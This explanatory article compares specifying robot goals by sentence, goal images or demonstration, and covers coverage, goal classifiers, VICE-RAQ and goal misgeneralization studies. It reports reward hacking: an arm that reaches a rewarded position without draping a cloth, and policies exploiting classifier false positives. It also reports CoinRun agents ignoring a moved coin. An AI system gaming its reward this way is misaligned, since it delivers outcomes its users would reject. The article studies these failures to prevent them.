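# Specifying a reward by sentence, goal image or demonstration: cost, ambiguity and coverage

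## What are the three ways to tell a learner its goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each state or episode. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A robot in a library or a kitchen has no score, so a person has to convey what counts as success. Instead of programming a reward, they can describe the goal in a sentence, show pictures of the finished task, or perform the task and record it. These methods differ in how much effort they take, how ambiguous they are, and how well the resulting reward works when the objects or the room change.

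### The parts of a reinforcement learner

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as learning a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions. At each step the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the learner receives a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action would have been right, so training uses only the rewards to shift the policy towards actions that led to larger totals.

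Training aims to raise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the quicker route has the higher total. The person's wishes affect this total only through the rewards, so the same algorithm learns a different task when given a different reward function.

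A reward function can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward for shelving a book is 1 when the book stands in a slot and 0 otherwise. This is simple to define, but an arm that starts by moving at random may go a very long time without receiving a 1. When it does receive one, the algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions led to it. A dense reward rises as the book gets closer to the slot. It guides the learner far better but usually takes more work to design.

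The difference between a state and an observation also matters for rewards that depend on pictures. The state is the condition of the world, including where every book is and how the gripper holds the one it carries. An observation is the data from the sensors. Murphy calls it perceptual aliasing when one image fits several states, as a picture of a door fits many places in a building. A camera straight in front of a shelf may produce nearly the same picture of a book pushed fully in and of a book that sticks out and is about to fall. A reward computed from that picture alone has to be nearly the same for both. Robotics papers often call the camera image "the state", which is convenient but hides this problem.

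### Why a camera makes the reward hard to write

With access to the true state, a reward function can be a few lines of code. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, use such a function for comparison in a simulated stacking task. It reads the blocks' coordinates from the simulator and returns 1 whenever a yellow block lies within a set horizontal and vertical distance of a red one. In a real room, there are no such coordinates to read. The robot arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) received colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers per image, none of which is the position of an object.

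An engineer can recover the missing information by adding sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture for tracking objects, and accelerometers for detecting whether a door has opened. Each new task needs its own equipment, which makes this approach impractical in most homes. The engineer can also write vision software that finds the objects in the image, but this means building by hand the perception that the robot was supposed to learn, and the hand-built part does not improve with practice. A person could instead judge every outcome. Singh and colleagues point out that people find it easier to recognise success than to program a test for it, but a training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, too many for a person to judge.

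A reward that is easy to measure can fail to capture the goal. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that depended only on the distance between the gripper and its intended end position, in a task where the arm had to drape a cloth over a box. The arm moved the gripper in a straight line to the right place and left the box undraped. It also received no camera images in that trial, so the reward was not the only handicap, but the reward was highest exactly where the arm ended up. This is reward exploitation, more often called reward hacking, in which the learner reaches states that earn a high reward but that the person would reject.

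### One shelf, three inputs

Suppose a robot arm holds a book in front of a shelf with several free slots, and any free slot will do. Singh and colleagues had a real arm learn this task, which they chose because no single picture of the result can show every way to succeed.

The person may supply a sentence, such as "put the book in an empty slot on the shelf". The system then needs grounding, a way to connect the words to the objects and relations visible in the scene. Current systems mostly get this from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can score how well a sentence fits a picture. In the simplest design, the model turns the sentence and the camera image into two vectors, called embeddings. Training has placed the embeddings of matching sentences and pictures close together, so the closeness of the two vectors serves as the reward.

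The person can also supply goal images. They put the book into a slot by hand, photograph the shelf, and perhaps repeat this with another slot. The photographs show only the outcome, so the robot is free to find its own way to reach it. The system has to work out which features of the photographs define success.

The third way is a demonstration, a recording of the book being shelved. The person can guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, and the recording can include camera images and the arm's actions. If the person films their own hands instead, the recording has images but no robot actions. All these recordings show the route the book took, including the side it approached from, whether it tilted before sliding in, and how fast it moved. Some of these details may be essential to the task, while others may just be the person's habits.

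*Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of robot manipulation by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), compares what the different inputs convey. It describes images as well suited to showing a desired arrangement of objects, and videos to showing how motion develops over time. It describes language as compact, easy to edit, and good for expressing abstract intent, relations, safety requirements and preferences. In the bookshelf example, language can express "without touching the vase" in four words, but a photograph of the shelved book beside an intact vase cannot, because the arm may have brushed the vase on the way.

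### What may vary and what may not

A scene configuration is one arrangement of objects, positions, colours, lighting and camera view. For example, a red book in the left slot, under a desk lamp, seen from the front, is one configuration, and moving the lamp gives another. The target concept is the set of all scene configurations that the person would accept as success.

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a standard test of robots that tidy and arrange things, puts nearly the same idea into notation. S* is the set of acceptable goal states, described by conditions that must all hold. For the shelf, these might be that the book is in a slot and stands upright. A separate function takes the starting state and S* and produces a goal specification g, which can be an image or a sentence, among other things. The robot receives g but never S*. Most of the difficulties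 in this subject arise because g is a single compact object that has to stand for a large set, and it is usually compatible with more than one set. Batra and colleagues describe both images and language as underspecified. Their states contain only the positions and orientations of objects, but the target concept must also range over colours, lighting and camera views, since a reward computed from pixels can react to any of these.

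An irrelevant attribute is a property of the scene that can change without affecting whether the goal is met. In the bookshelf example, the colour of the spine, the titles of the neighbouring books, the lamp, a small shift of the camera and the choice among the free slots are all irrelevant. Relevance depends on the goal, so it cannot be determined from the scene alone. If the person wanted the book in the leftmost free slot, the choice of slot would matter, but a photograph of the book there might be identical to one given by a person who would accept any free slot.

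A reward is invariant if its value does not change when an irrelevant attribute does, so r(s) = r(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in something irrelevant. Invariance alone is easy to get, since a reward that is always 0 has it. It is harder to make the reward sensitive to relevant attributes as well, so that it stays the same when someone switches on the lamp but drops when the book lies flat on top of the shelf.

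Coverage is the degree to which a set of examples varies in everything the target concept leaves free. Fifty photographs of the same red book in the same slot have poor coverage, and a dozen that mix books, slots and lighting do better. People who specify a goal by pictures hope that coverage will make the reward invariant to these differences, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues argue that a user may need such a varied set to be sure of it. Someone who writes a sentence doesn't have to provide coverage, because "book" already refers to books of every colour. But a vision-language model learns the word from pictures, so those pictures need coverage instead. If they showed few books seen edge-on in a dim room, the reward may well fail in those conditions.

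### A reward, or an input to a trained policy

The same sentence can enter a robot system through the reward function or through the policy, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other. In Murphy's notation, the reward function is R(s, a | g), a number for taking action a in state s given goal g. A goal-conditioned policy is π(a | s, g), which gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for that state and goal.

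When a sentence such as "put the book in an empty slot on the shelf" is used as a reward, the system compares it with each camera image and produces a score. The arm makes repeated attempts, and training gradually finds a policy that earns high scores. After training, the sentence is no longer needed, and the policy only shelves books. A conditioned policy, by contrast, has already been trained on many tasks, each paired with an instruction, before the person gives it a sentence. It takes that sentence and the current image as input and outputs an action. The system doesn't need to compute a reward at this stage, and the policy doesn't learn. Yao and colleagues describe this as a change from language as a "goal specifier" to language as a "behavior specifier". Pictures and videos can also be used in both ways.

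A reward and a conditioned policy can fail for different reasons. A researcher can test a reward on stored images, without a robot, by checking whether successes score above failures. A conditioned policy has to act, and if it drops the book, it may have misinterpreted the sentence or only gripped the book badly. Errors in a reward are also more dangerous than their frequency suggests, because training searches for high scores and so tends to find the few images that the model scores too highly. A conditioned policy in use runs no such search, though it can still act wrongly in scenes unlike those in its training. If a policy follows "put the book in an empty slot" in an unfamiliar room, that is therefore decent evidence that a model can ground the sentence there, but much weaker evidence that a reward computed from the sentence would remain accurate through thousands of attempts to maximise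 it. This limitation applies to much of the published evidence on unfamiliar objects and rooms, which concerns conditioned policies.

Some systems use goal text both to compute rewards and as an input to the policy. Mahmoudieh and colleagues first computed rewards from goal texts and trained a separate policy for each task. They then recorded these policies, paired each recording with its text, and trained one further policy to reproduce the actions when given the image and the text. This last policy accepts a new goal text without new training. Yao and colleagues describe a mixed case, V-GPS, which uses a learned, language-dependent estimate of future reward to choose among the actions that an already trained policy proposes.

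A third use of demonstrations, behavioural cloning, is easy to confuse with the other two. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, so the demonstration is training data rather than an input to a finished policy. Of the three, only inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function for a learner to maximise, which it infers from the demonstrator's behaviour.

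The table below describes how each kind of goal is used to produce a reward. The vision-language models in its last column usually come already trained on someone else's very large collection of captioned images, whereas the goal classifiers, which estimate the probability that an image shows success, are trained on the person's own photographs.

| Input | What the person gives | What the system has to infer | Trained model it relies on |
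|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Put the book in an empty slot on the shelf" | Which things in the image the words refer to, and whether the described relation holds | A vision-language model |
| Goal images | One or more photographs of the shelved book | Which features of the photographs matter, and how far a new scene may differ from them | A goal classifier, or an image model whose embeddings allow a comparison |
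| Demonstration | A recording of the shelving, with or without the robot's actions | What the person was trying to achieve, apart from how they happened to move | A reward model fitted by inverse reinforcement learning |

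## Why does one goal image not fix a goal, and how many images do?

A photograph of a finished task shows one arrangement of the scene, but the goal usually covers many. Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the example of a robot that must go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. The user supplies a picture of a red chair beside a plant with a yellow flower. The robot may move away from a blue chair beside a red flower, even though that scene satisfies the request equally well. Whether this happens depends on the robot's image representation, meaning the features its vision model extracts from a picture and the weight each one carries.

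In a toy example, a model turns every picture into three numbers. The first is 1 if a chair stands next to a plant and 0 otherwise. The second is w if the chair is red and 0 if it is blue, and the third is w if the flower is yellow and 0 if it is red. The goal photograph, which shows a red chair next to a yellow-flowered plant, becomes (1, w, w), and the reward rises as the current view gets closer to that point. A blue chair beside a red flower becomes (1, 0, 0), which is w√2 away. A red chair and a yellow-flowered plant at opposite ends of the room become (0, w, w), which is 1 away. Once w exceeds about 0.71, the scene with the chair and plant apart earns the higher reward, even though it fails the task. If w is 0, the representation doesn't depend on either colour, and one photograph is enough.

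The user cannot determine w from the photograph, and a real embedding has hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Mahmoudieh and colleagues argue that this is why a varied set of images is needed, which could be very expensive to collect, but they do not test the argument. In their simulated experiments, a goal classifier trained on pictures of the finished task did as well as their language-based reward. However, those tasks specified the colours of the blocks and pucks, so colour was relevant.

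### Too much detail and too little

*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) proposes hand-drawn sketches as goals, partly because photographs contain so much unnecessary detail. The paper notes that a goal image can be tied to the room where it was taken and, citing earlier work, that policies conditioned on goal images are prone to fail when the lighting, the look of the objects or the background texture changes. This evidence concerns conditioned policies, but a reward that compares images is exposed to the same changes.

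Batra and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an object is out of view in the goal image and many placements of it fit the image equally well. It is also hard to show that one object is inside another. A photograph of a tidy kitchen with its drawers closed specifies the colour of the tea towel, which doesn't matter, but not whether the knives are in the drawer.

The reward can be too low for scenes the person would accept, because the goal image includes details that don't matter, or too high for scenes they would reject, because it leaves out details that do. More photographs of the same kind help only with the unnecessary details. Showing hidden objects requires moving the camera, and Batra and colleagues suggest a goal video, a sequence of images from viewpoints the designer chooses to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

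### Counting the photographs

To estimate how many photographs would remove the excess detail, suppose the scene has k irrelevant attributes with two values each, such as a red or blue chair and a lamp that is on or off. In each new photograph, every attribute takes either value with equal probability, independently of the others. The learner simply treats every property shared by all its photographs as a condition for success. A property they share by accident therefore becomes a spurious condition that the person does not require.

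After one photograph, all k attributes are spurious conditions. Each further photograph matches the first in any given attribute with probability 1/2, so the attribute stays the same across n photographs with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and the learner retains k/2ⁿ⁻¹ spurious conditions on average. An attribute causes the learner to reject a new, acceptable scene only if the attribute was constant in the photographs and differs in the new scene, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The learner therefore accepts such a scene with probability (1 − 1/2ⁿ)ᵏ. The table gives the results for ten attributes.

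| Photographs | Spurious conditions left, on average | Chance of accepting a new acceptable scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 73% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.04 | 98% |

Nine photographs is a small number, and doubling the attributes to twenty raises it only to ten. But these numbers assume that the attributes vary between photographs. If every photograph comes from a single unchanged scene, the learner still has ten spurious conditions after a thousand pictures. If six attributes change but four, such as the wall and the floor, never do, the learner cannot get below four spurious conditions and will accept at most one in 16 acceptable scenes.

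Rare variants also increase the number of images needed. If folding chairs appear in 5% of scenes, 20 random photographs miss them with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%. It takes 59 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 299 if the variant appears in only 1% of scenes.

Someone who thinks of folding chairs can fetch one and photograph it once. In the ten-attribute case, two photographs specify the goal as well as nine or more if the second differs from the first in every irrelevant attribute. Variety therefore matters much more than number. But the person has to think of each attribute and be able to change it, and few people will change something like the color of a wall.

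The calculation also rests on a favorable assumption about the learner, that a single counterexample permanently rules out a condition. But a neural network learns by reducing its average error over the whole set. If one photograph in 59 shows a folding chair, the network may fit the other 58 well and adjust very little to that one.

### What negative examples add

Photographs of success can only remove conditions from the goal, so a learner that sees nothing else may remove too many. A reward of 1 for every possible image would fit those photographs perfectly. A negative example, an image of a scene that the person would reject, rules this out. A photograph of the same red chair with the plant across the room shows that nearness matters, most clearly if nothing else has changed. Batra and colleagues similarly suggest that robots learning a goal by exploring a room in its finished state could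 also explore "non-goal" environments, which could help them separate important attributes from unimportant ones.

Badly chosen negatives can also create shortcuts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) recounts an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately choosing pictures in which all the wolves and none of the huskies were in snow. The classifier labelled pictures with snow "wolf" and pictures without it "husky", whatever the animal looked like. Huskies photographed in snow would have made this rule fail during training. Similarly, if every successful scene contains a red chair and every failed scene a blue one, a classifier can separate them by colour alone, so the negatives should share the irrelevant attributes of the positives.

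Even good negative examples do not replace varied positive ones. A learner that requires both a red chair and a plant beside it will correctly reject every red chair without a plant, but it will also wrongly reject a blue chair with a plant beside it.

### How people generalise from a few examples

People can often learn what a word means without negative examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how adults and children infer the meaning of a new noun. If someone points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Three more Dalmatians called feps fit all three meanings, so a learner that only rules out contradicted meanings would learn nothing from them. Yet "Dalmatian" now seems the better guess, because four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog" and the examples were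 a random sample of dogs.

Their model uses Bayes' rule. Each candidate meaning h has a prior probability p(h), which reflects what the learner expects words to mean, and a likelihood p(X | h), the probability of seeing the examples X if h is right. The product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to 1, is the learner's new degree of belief in h. If the n examples are independent random draws from the things the word covers, then

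p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

provided that every example falls under h, and 0 otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller categories that fit the examples gain on larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose there are 20 dogs for every Dalmatian, and the learner initially considers "dog" 50 times as likely a meaning as "Dalmatian", because everyday nouns tend to name categories of that breadth. After one Dalmatian, "dog" still leads by 50 to 20. After two, "Dalmatian" leads by 400 to 50, and after four by 160,000 to 50. To decide whether a new animal is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include both that animal and the earlier examples.

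Xu and Tenenbaum ran three experiments in which adults and four-year-olds learned new words from one or several examples, then chose other objects the words applied to. After seeing one Dalmatian, people tended to extend the word to other dogs, but after seeing three, they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians. Seeing three dogs of different breeds made them more willing to extend the word to dogs in general than seeing one example did. Counting how often the word occurs with each feature cannot explain the narrowing, because dog features and Dalmatian features both accompany the word every time, whether the learner sees three Dalmatians or the same one three times.

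A learner that interpreted goal images in this way would do worse with extra photographs of the same scene. If half of all acceptable scenes contain a red chair, nine photographs of red chairs favour "red chair next to a plant" over "chair next to a plant" by 2⁹, or 512, to 1. This inference is sound only if the photographs are independent draws from the acceptable scenes, which nine pictures of one living room are not. Xu and Tenenbaum say that the size principle is rational only as far as this sampling assumption holds. People seem partly sensitive to the assumption. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed the principle more often, though still not consistently, when the task made random sampling explicit.

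The prior matters at least as much as the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum note that if every possible set of objects had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples, so the learner would never generalise. The learner in the table generalised because it had a strong built-in prior. Its ten two-valued attributes give 1,024 scenes and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of scenes, but it considered only the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets defined by fixing each attribute to one of its two values or leaving it free. In an image model, the architecture and earlier training act as the prior, so no fixed number of goal images can be right for every model.

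### The coin that never moved

Poor coverage can spoil a task even when it isn't specified with images. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which is what the researchers wanted, and 0 for everything else. They trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

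The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and got over the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in an unfamiliar environment but pursues a different goal from the one the reward specified in training.

Much of the failure didn't show in the agent's score, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm, and their agent earned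 almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned in place of the coin. Their algorithm trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. If the policy had matched the critic's estimates, the character would have stayed at the wall, but it ran through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The policy and the critic had learned different properties shared by the levels they both trained on.

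It is hard to predict which shared property a network will learn to pursue. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger study. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in sequence, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, though how much more depended on the shape and colour. A user therefore has little basis for expecting a model to ignore colour.

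Brown and Young also found that an agent kept preferring features of its first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. They studied sequences of goals rather than growing sets of photographs, but the result suggests that varying the examples from the start is safer than adding the missing ones later.

The attribute that stays constant may also be one that nobody would think to vary. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had met situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

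### How much variation is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues had an agent search for cheese within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

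In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the threshold in three grid worlds. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can lose reward there, for example because the cheese is not in its usual corner. They varied the share of these levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

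Their theory explains why small shares fail. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average, because it does as well as possible in all the other levels. For example, if cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of levels, a policy that ignores it lowers its average reward by at most 0.01. Real training stops somewhere near the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01, the policy may still run to the corner.

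The reward was correct in all these experiments, including in the rare levels. Coverage therefore matters both in the examples that define the reward and in the scenes where the learner practises. Specifying the goal in a sentence avoids the need for varied goal images, but a robot that practises only with red chairs may still learn to look for something red.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy for the second problem. Their regret-based methods train the agent more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the most any policy could get there. These include levels where the agent ignores the cheese. In the world with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which calculated regret exactly, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested. With estimated regret, however,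 the same method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex world, where the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

These methods rely on the reward being accurate in the rare scenes they select. A reward learned from goal images may not be, because it is most likely to be wrong in scenes missing from the photographs. If no photograph showed a blue chair, extra practice with blue chairs could reinforce the reward's errors.

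## How is a set of goal images turned into a reward?

The simplest reward needs one goal image and a vision model that somebody else has already trained. The model's encoder φ turns the current camera image o and the goal image g into vectors, and the reward is the distance between them with a minus sign:

r(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

The reward is 0 when the two vectors coincide and negative otherwise. It is dense because it usually changes a little with every movement of the arm. The person doesn't have to train anything.

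The reward depends on the camera image only through its embedding φ(o), so if a change to the lamp or anything else in the image leaves the embedding the same, the reward stays the same too. A change that alters the embedding almost always alters the reward, because two different embeddings are equally far from the goal only by coincidence.

The encoder acquired its invariances before anyone chose a goal, and they suit some goals better than others. An encoder that ignores small shifts in position works for placing a chair near a plant but not for centring a mug on a coaster. An encoder's invariances also differ from those of human sight. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) misdirected a robot planner with a change to the goal image too small to see, although random noise twice as strong did no harm.

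Most of the distance to a goal image may have nothing to do with the object that matters. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses an encoder that divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers. Its basic cost is the average squared difference over all 327,680 numbers. A book that covers five patches would supply about 2% of the terms, and the wall, the shelf and the other books would supply nearly all the rest.

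With several goal images, the reward also has to combine the distances to them. Suppose a book in the left slot has the value 0 on some axis of the embedding and a book in the right slot has the value 10. The average squared distance to both is smallest at 5, which might be a book jammed against the divider between the slots. Using the distance to the nearer image avoids this, but that distance still depends on irrelevant details of the image, such as the lamp and wall, because it doesn't isolate what the successful scenes have in common.

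### Training a classifier on the images

A goal classifier can, at least in principle, learn which features matter. A person supplies images labelled as successes or failures, and a network learns to estimate p(success | s), the probability that state s is a success. If the same wall appears behind successes and failures, it does not help the network tell them apart. The reward is log p(success | s), so a state rated 99% likely to be a success gets a reward of −0.01, one rated 50% gets −0.69, and one rated 1% gets −4.6. Singh and colleagues note that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which makes it denser than a reward of 1 or 0.

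The classifier is unreliable on images unlike any in its training set. Suppose the failures show books lying on the table or held in the gripper at a distance. If the arm lifts a book until its spine fills the camera's view, the picture resembles neither the goal images nor the failures. The classifier could give it any score, including 0.95, because training on ordinary photographs does not ensure that the score will be low.

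Such errors do damage even when rare, because training pushes the policy toward states that score highly. If a training run passes through 100,000 states and the classifier wrongly rates one in a thousand as a success, there are 100 false successes, and the policy can exploit the reward by reliably reaching just one of them. Singh and colleagues say that the amount of exploitation depends heavily on the negative examples, and that ruling it out would require negatives covering the entire state space. It isn't possible to collect images of every failure.

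### VICE: the policy supplies the failures

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) had the policy produce the negative examples. Their method, VICE, treats success as an event that may or may not happen at each time step. It replaces a hand-written reward with log p(e = 1 | s, a), the logarithm of the probability that the event happens (e = 1) when the robot takes action a in state s.

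The person also decides when the event should happen. It can be at every step, as when balancing, at one particular step, or at any step before the episode ends. The last option suits most goals of the "put the book away" kind. If Q(s, a) is the log-probability that the event happens now or later, and V(s′) is the corresponding quantity for the next state s′, then

Q(s, a) = log[p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) · E(exp V(s′))]

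where E is the average over possible next states. The event happens now, or it doesn't and there is still a chance of it happening later. In a simulated task where an arm threw a block at a target, asking for success at any step brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at its closest, compared with 0.36 when asking for success at every step. The five trials varied by more than that difference, however.

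Fu and colleagues point out that, in this framework, standard inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to an expert who makes the event happen at every step, which is why it needs whole demonstrations. If the event only has to happen once, images of that moment are enough.

VICE learns the event probabilities in a loop:

1. The person provides examples of success.
2. The robot acts with its current policy and stores the states it passes through.
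3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the person's examples from the policy's states, all of which count as negatives.
4. The policy trains on a reward computed from the discriminator, and the loop returns to step 2.

The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is the score that the network learns, π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the person's examples. The 2018 paper writes p where the 2019 paper has exp f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D equals π / (exp f + π), the denominators cancel and leave

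log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The first term represents the goal and, according to Fu and colleagues, converges to the log-probability of success. The second term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it keeps the robot trying alternatives. An ordinary discriminator would become useless as the policy improved, because examples and policy states would look alike and it would output 1/2 everywhere. With π in the formula, D can be 1/2 for every pair while f is still higher for some actions than for others.

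Suppose the arm gets a high reward by holding the spine up to the camera. It does this more often, which adds more of those images to the negatives. The value of f for those images then drops, and the reward disappears. Images of real successes also end up among the negatives, since nobody checks the labels, but the person's examples raise their score again.

That protection covers only successes that resemble an example. If the photographs show two slots and the robot finds a third, nothing in the examples distinguishes this success from a trick, so training will tend to lower the score the discriminator gives it. VICE therefore increases the need for varied successes, though it reduces the need for varied failures.

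Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a plain classifier trained on the same successes and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, for the version that requires success at every step.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Plain classifier | VICE | True success signal |
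|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a spot, from joint angles and position | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with an arm, from images and joint readings | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so the plain classifier barely got it moving in the right direction. In two tasks, training with VICE even worked better than training with the true signal, most likely because the true signal is sparse, while the learned reward rises gradually on the way to the goal.

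The 2018 paper's method needed a lot of examples, though. Singh and colleagues give two figures, several thousand in one place and about 50,000 for images in another. The paper's image-based tasks used 1,000 and 10,000 examples, so "several thousand" is a fair summary, but 50,000 doesn't match any of its experiments.

### VICE-RAQ: asking about the likeliest successes

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by having a person label some of the states the robot visits. At fixed intervals, their system picks the state with the highest estimated probability of success from those visited since the last query, and shows its image to the person, who answers yes or no to whether it shows success. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), and its combination with VICE is called VICE-RAQ.

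A more common rule in machine learning is to ask about the image the classifier is least sure of, where the probability is near 1/2. The researchers found that this did not work very well. The rule is meant to make the classifier accurate everywhere, whereas the policy moves toward the states with the highest scores. Consider three images with estimated probabilities of 0.97, 0.5 and 0.02. The common rule would select the second, but if the first is a failure, the robot is probably already learning to repeat it. A false positive has a high score by definition, so asking about the highest-scoring images is the quickest way to find one. Successes are also rare early in training, and most of the borderline images would be failures from which the classifier learns little.

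When RAQ is used alone, a "no" answer adds the image to the negatives, which directly corrects the false positive. In VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because every state the policy visits already counts as a negative. Only a "yes" adds an image to the training set. The discriminator therefore removes false positives, while the questions mainly enlarge the set of successes. They can add a kind of success that the original photographs missed, provided that the classifier already rates it highly enough to ask about.

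Three further changes made the method practical on a real robot. The learner reuses stored experience instead of discarding it after each update, so it needs tens of thousands of steps rather than millions. The original VICE required an action with every success example. A photograph doesn't include one, so the new version samples an action from the current policy. The classifier also trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. This technique, called mixup, makes the classifier's output change more gradually between failure and success.

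The researchers tested four methods on a real arm, giving each 80 images of success per task, and evaluated each trained policy over ten trials. The question counts in the table apply to RAQ and VICE-RAQ.

| Task | Questions | Practice time | Plain classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
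| Putting a book into a free slot | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would get all ten trials right in about 6% of such tests, but luck cannot explain a difference between 0% and 100%. The results for VICE and RAQ are harder to interpret. In simulation, VICE learned to push the mug in all five runs from 10 goal images, yet on the real arm it failed completely with 80. The simulated runs of both methods also varied a lot on the harder tasks, so their ranking on any one real task may be weak evidence of which is better.

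A set of goal images can show that more than one outcome is acceptable, which a single image can't. In the bookshelf task, the 80 photographs included books in both free slots, and the arm started from different positions. It usually put the book into the nearer slot, where it could get a high reward sooner. With a single goal image and a reward based on distance from it, the arm would have carried the book to the pictured slot every time, even from the far side of the shelf.

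The set covered that one attribute well because the researchers knew to vary it. The trials varied where the arm or the mug started, but the paper describes no tests with a different book, shelf or room. The result therefore shows that a classifier can accept two kinds of success it has seen, but not whether it would accept others.

### Planners that use goal images now

VICE-RAQ trained small networks from scratch for each task. An active line of work in 2025 and 2026 has returned to embedding distance, using encoders pretrained on very large collections of images or video. It pairs them with a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. A planner uses the world model to compare possible actions before the robot moves. The distance to the goal image serves as the reward, and no policy has to be trained.

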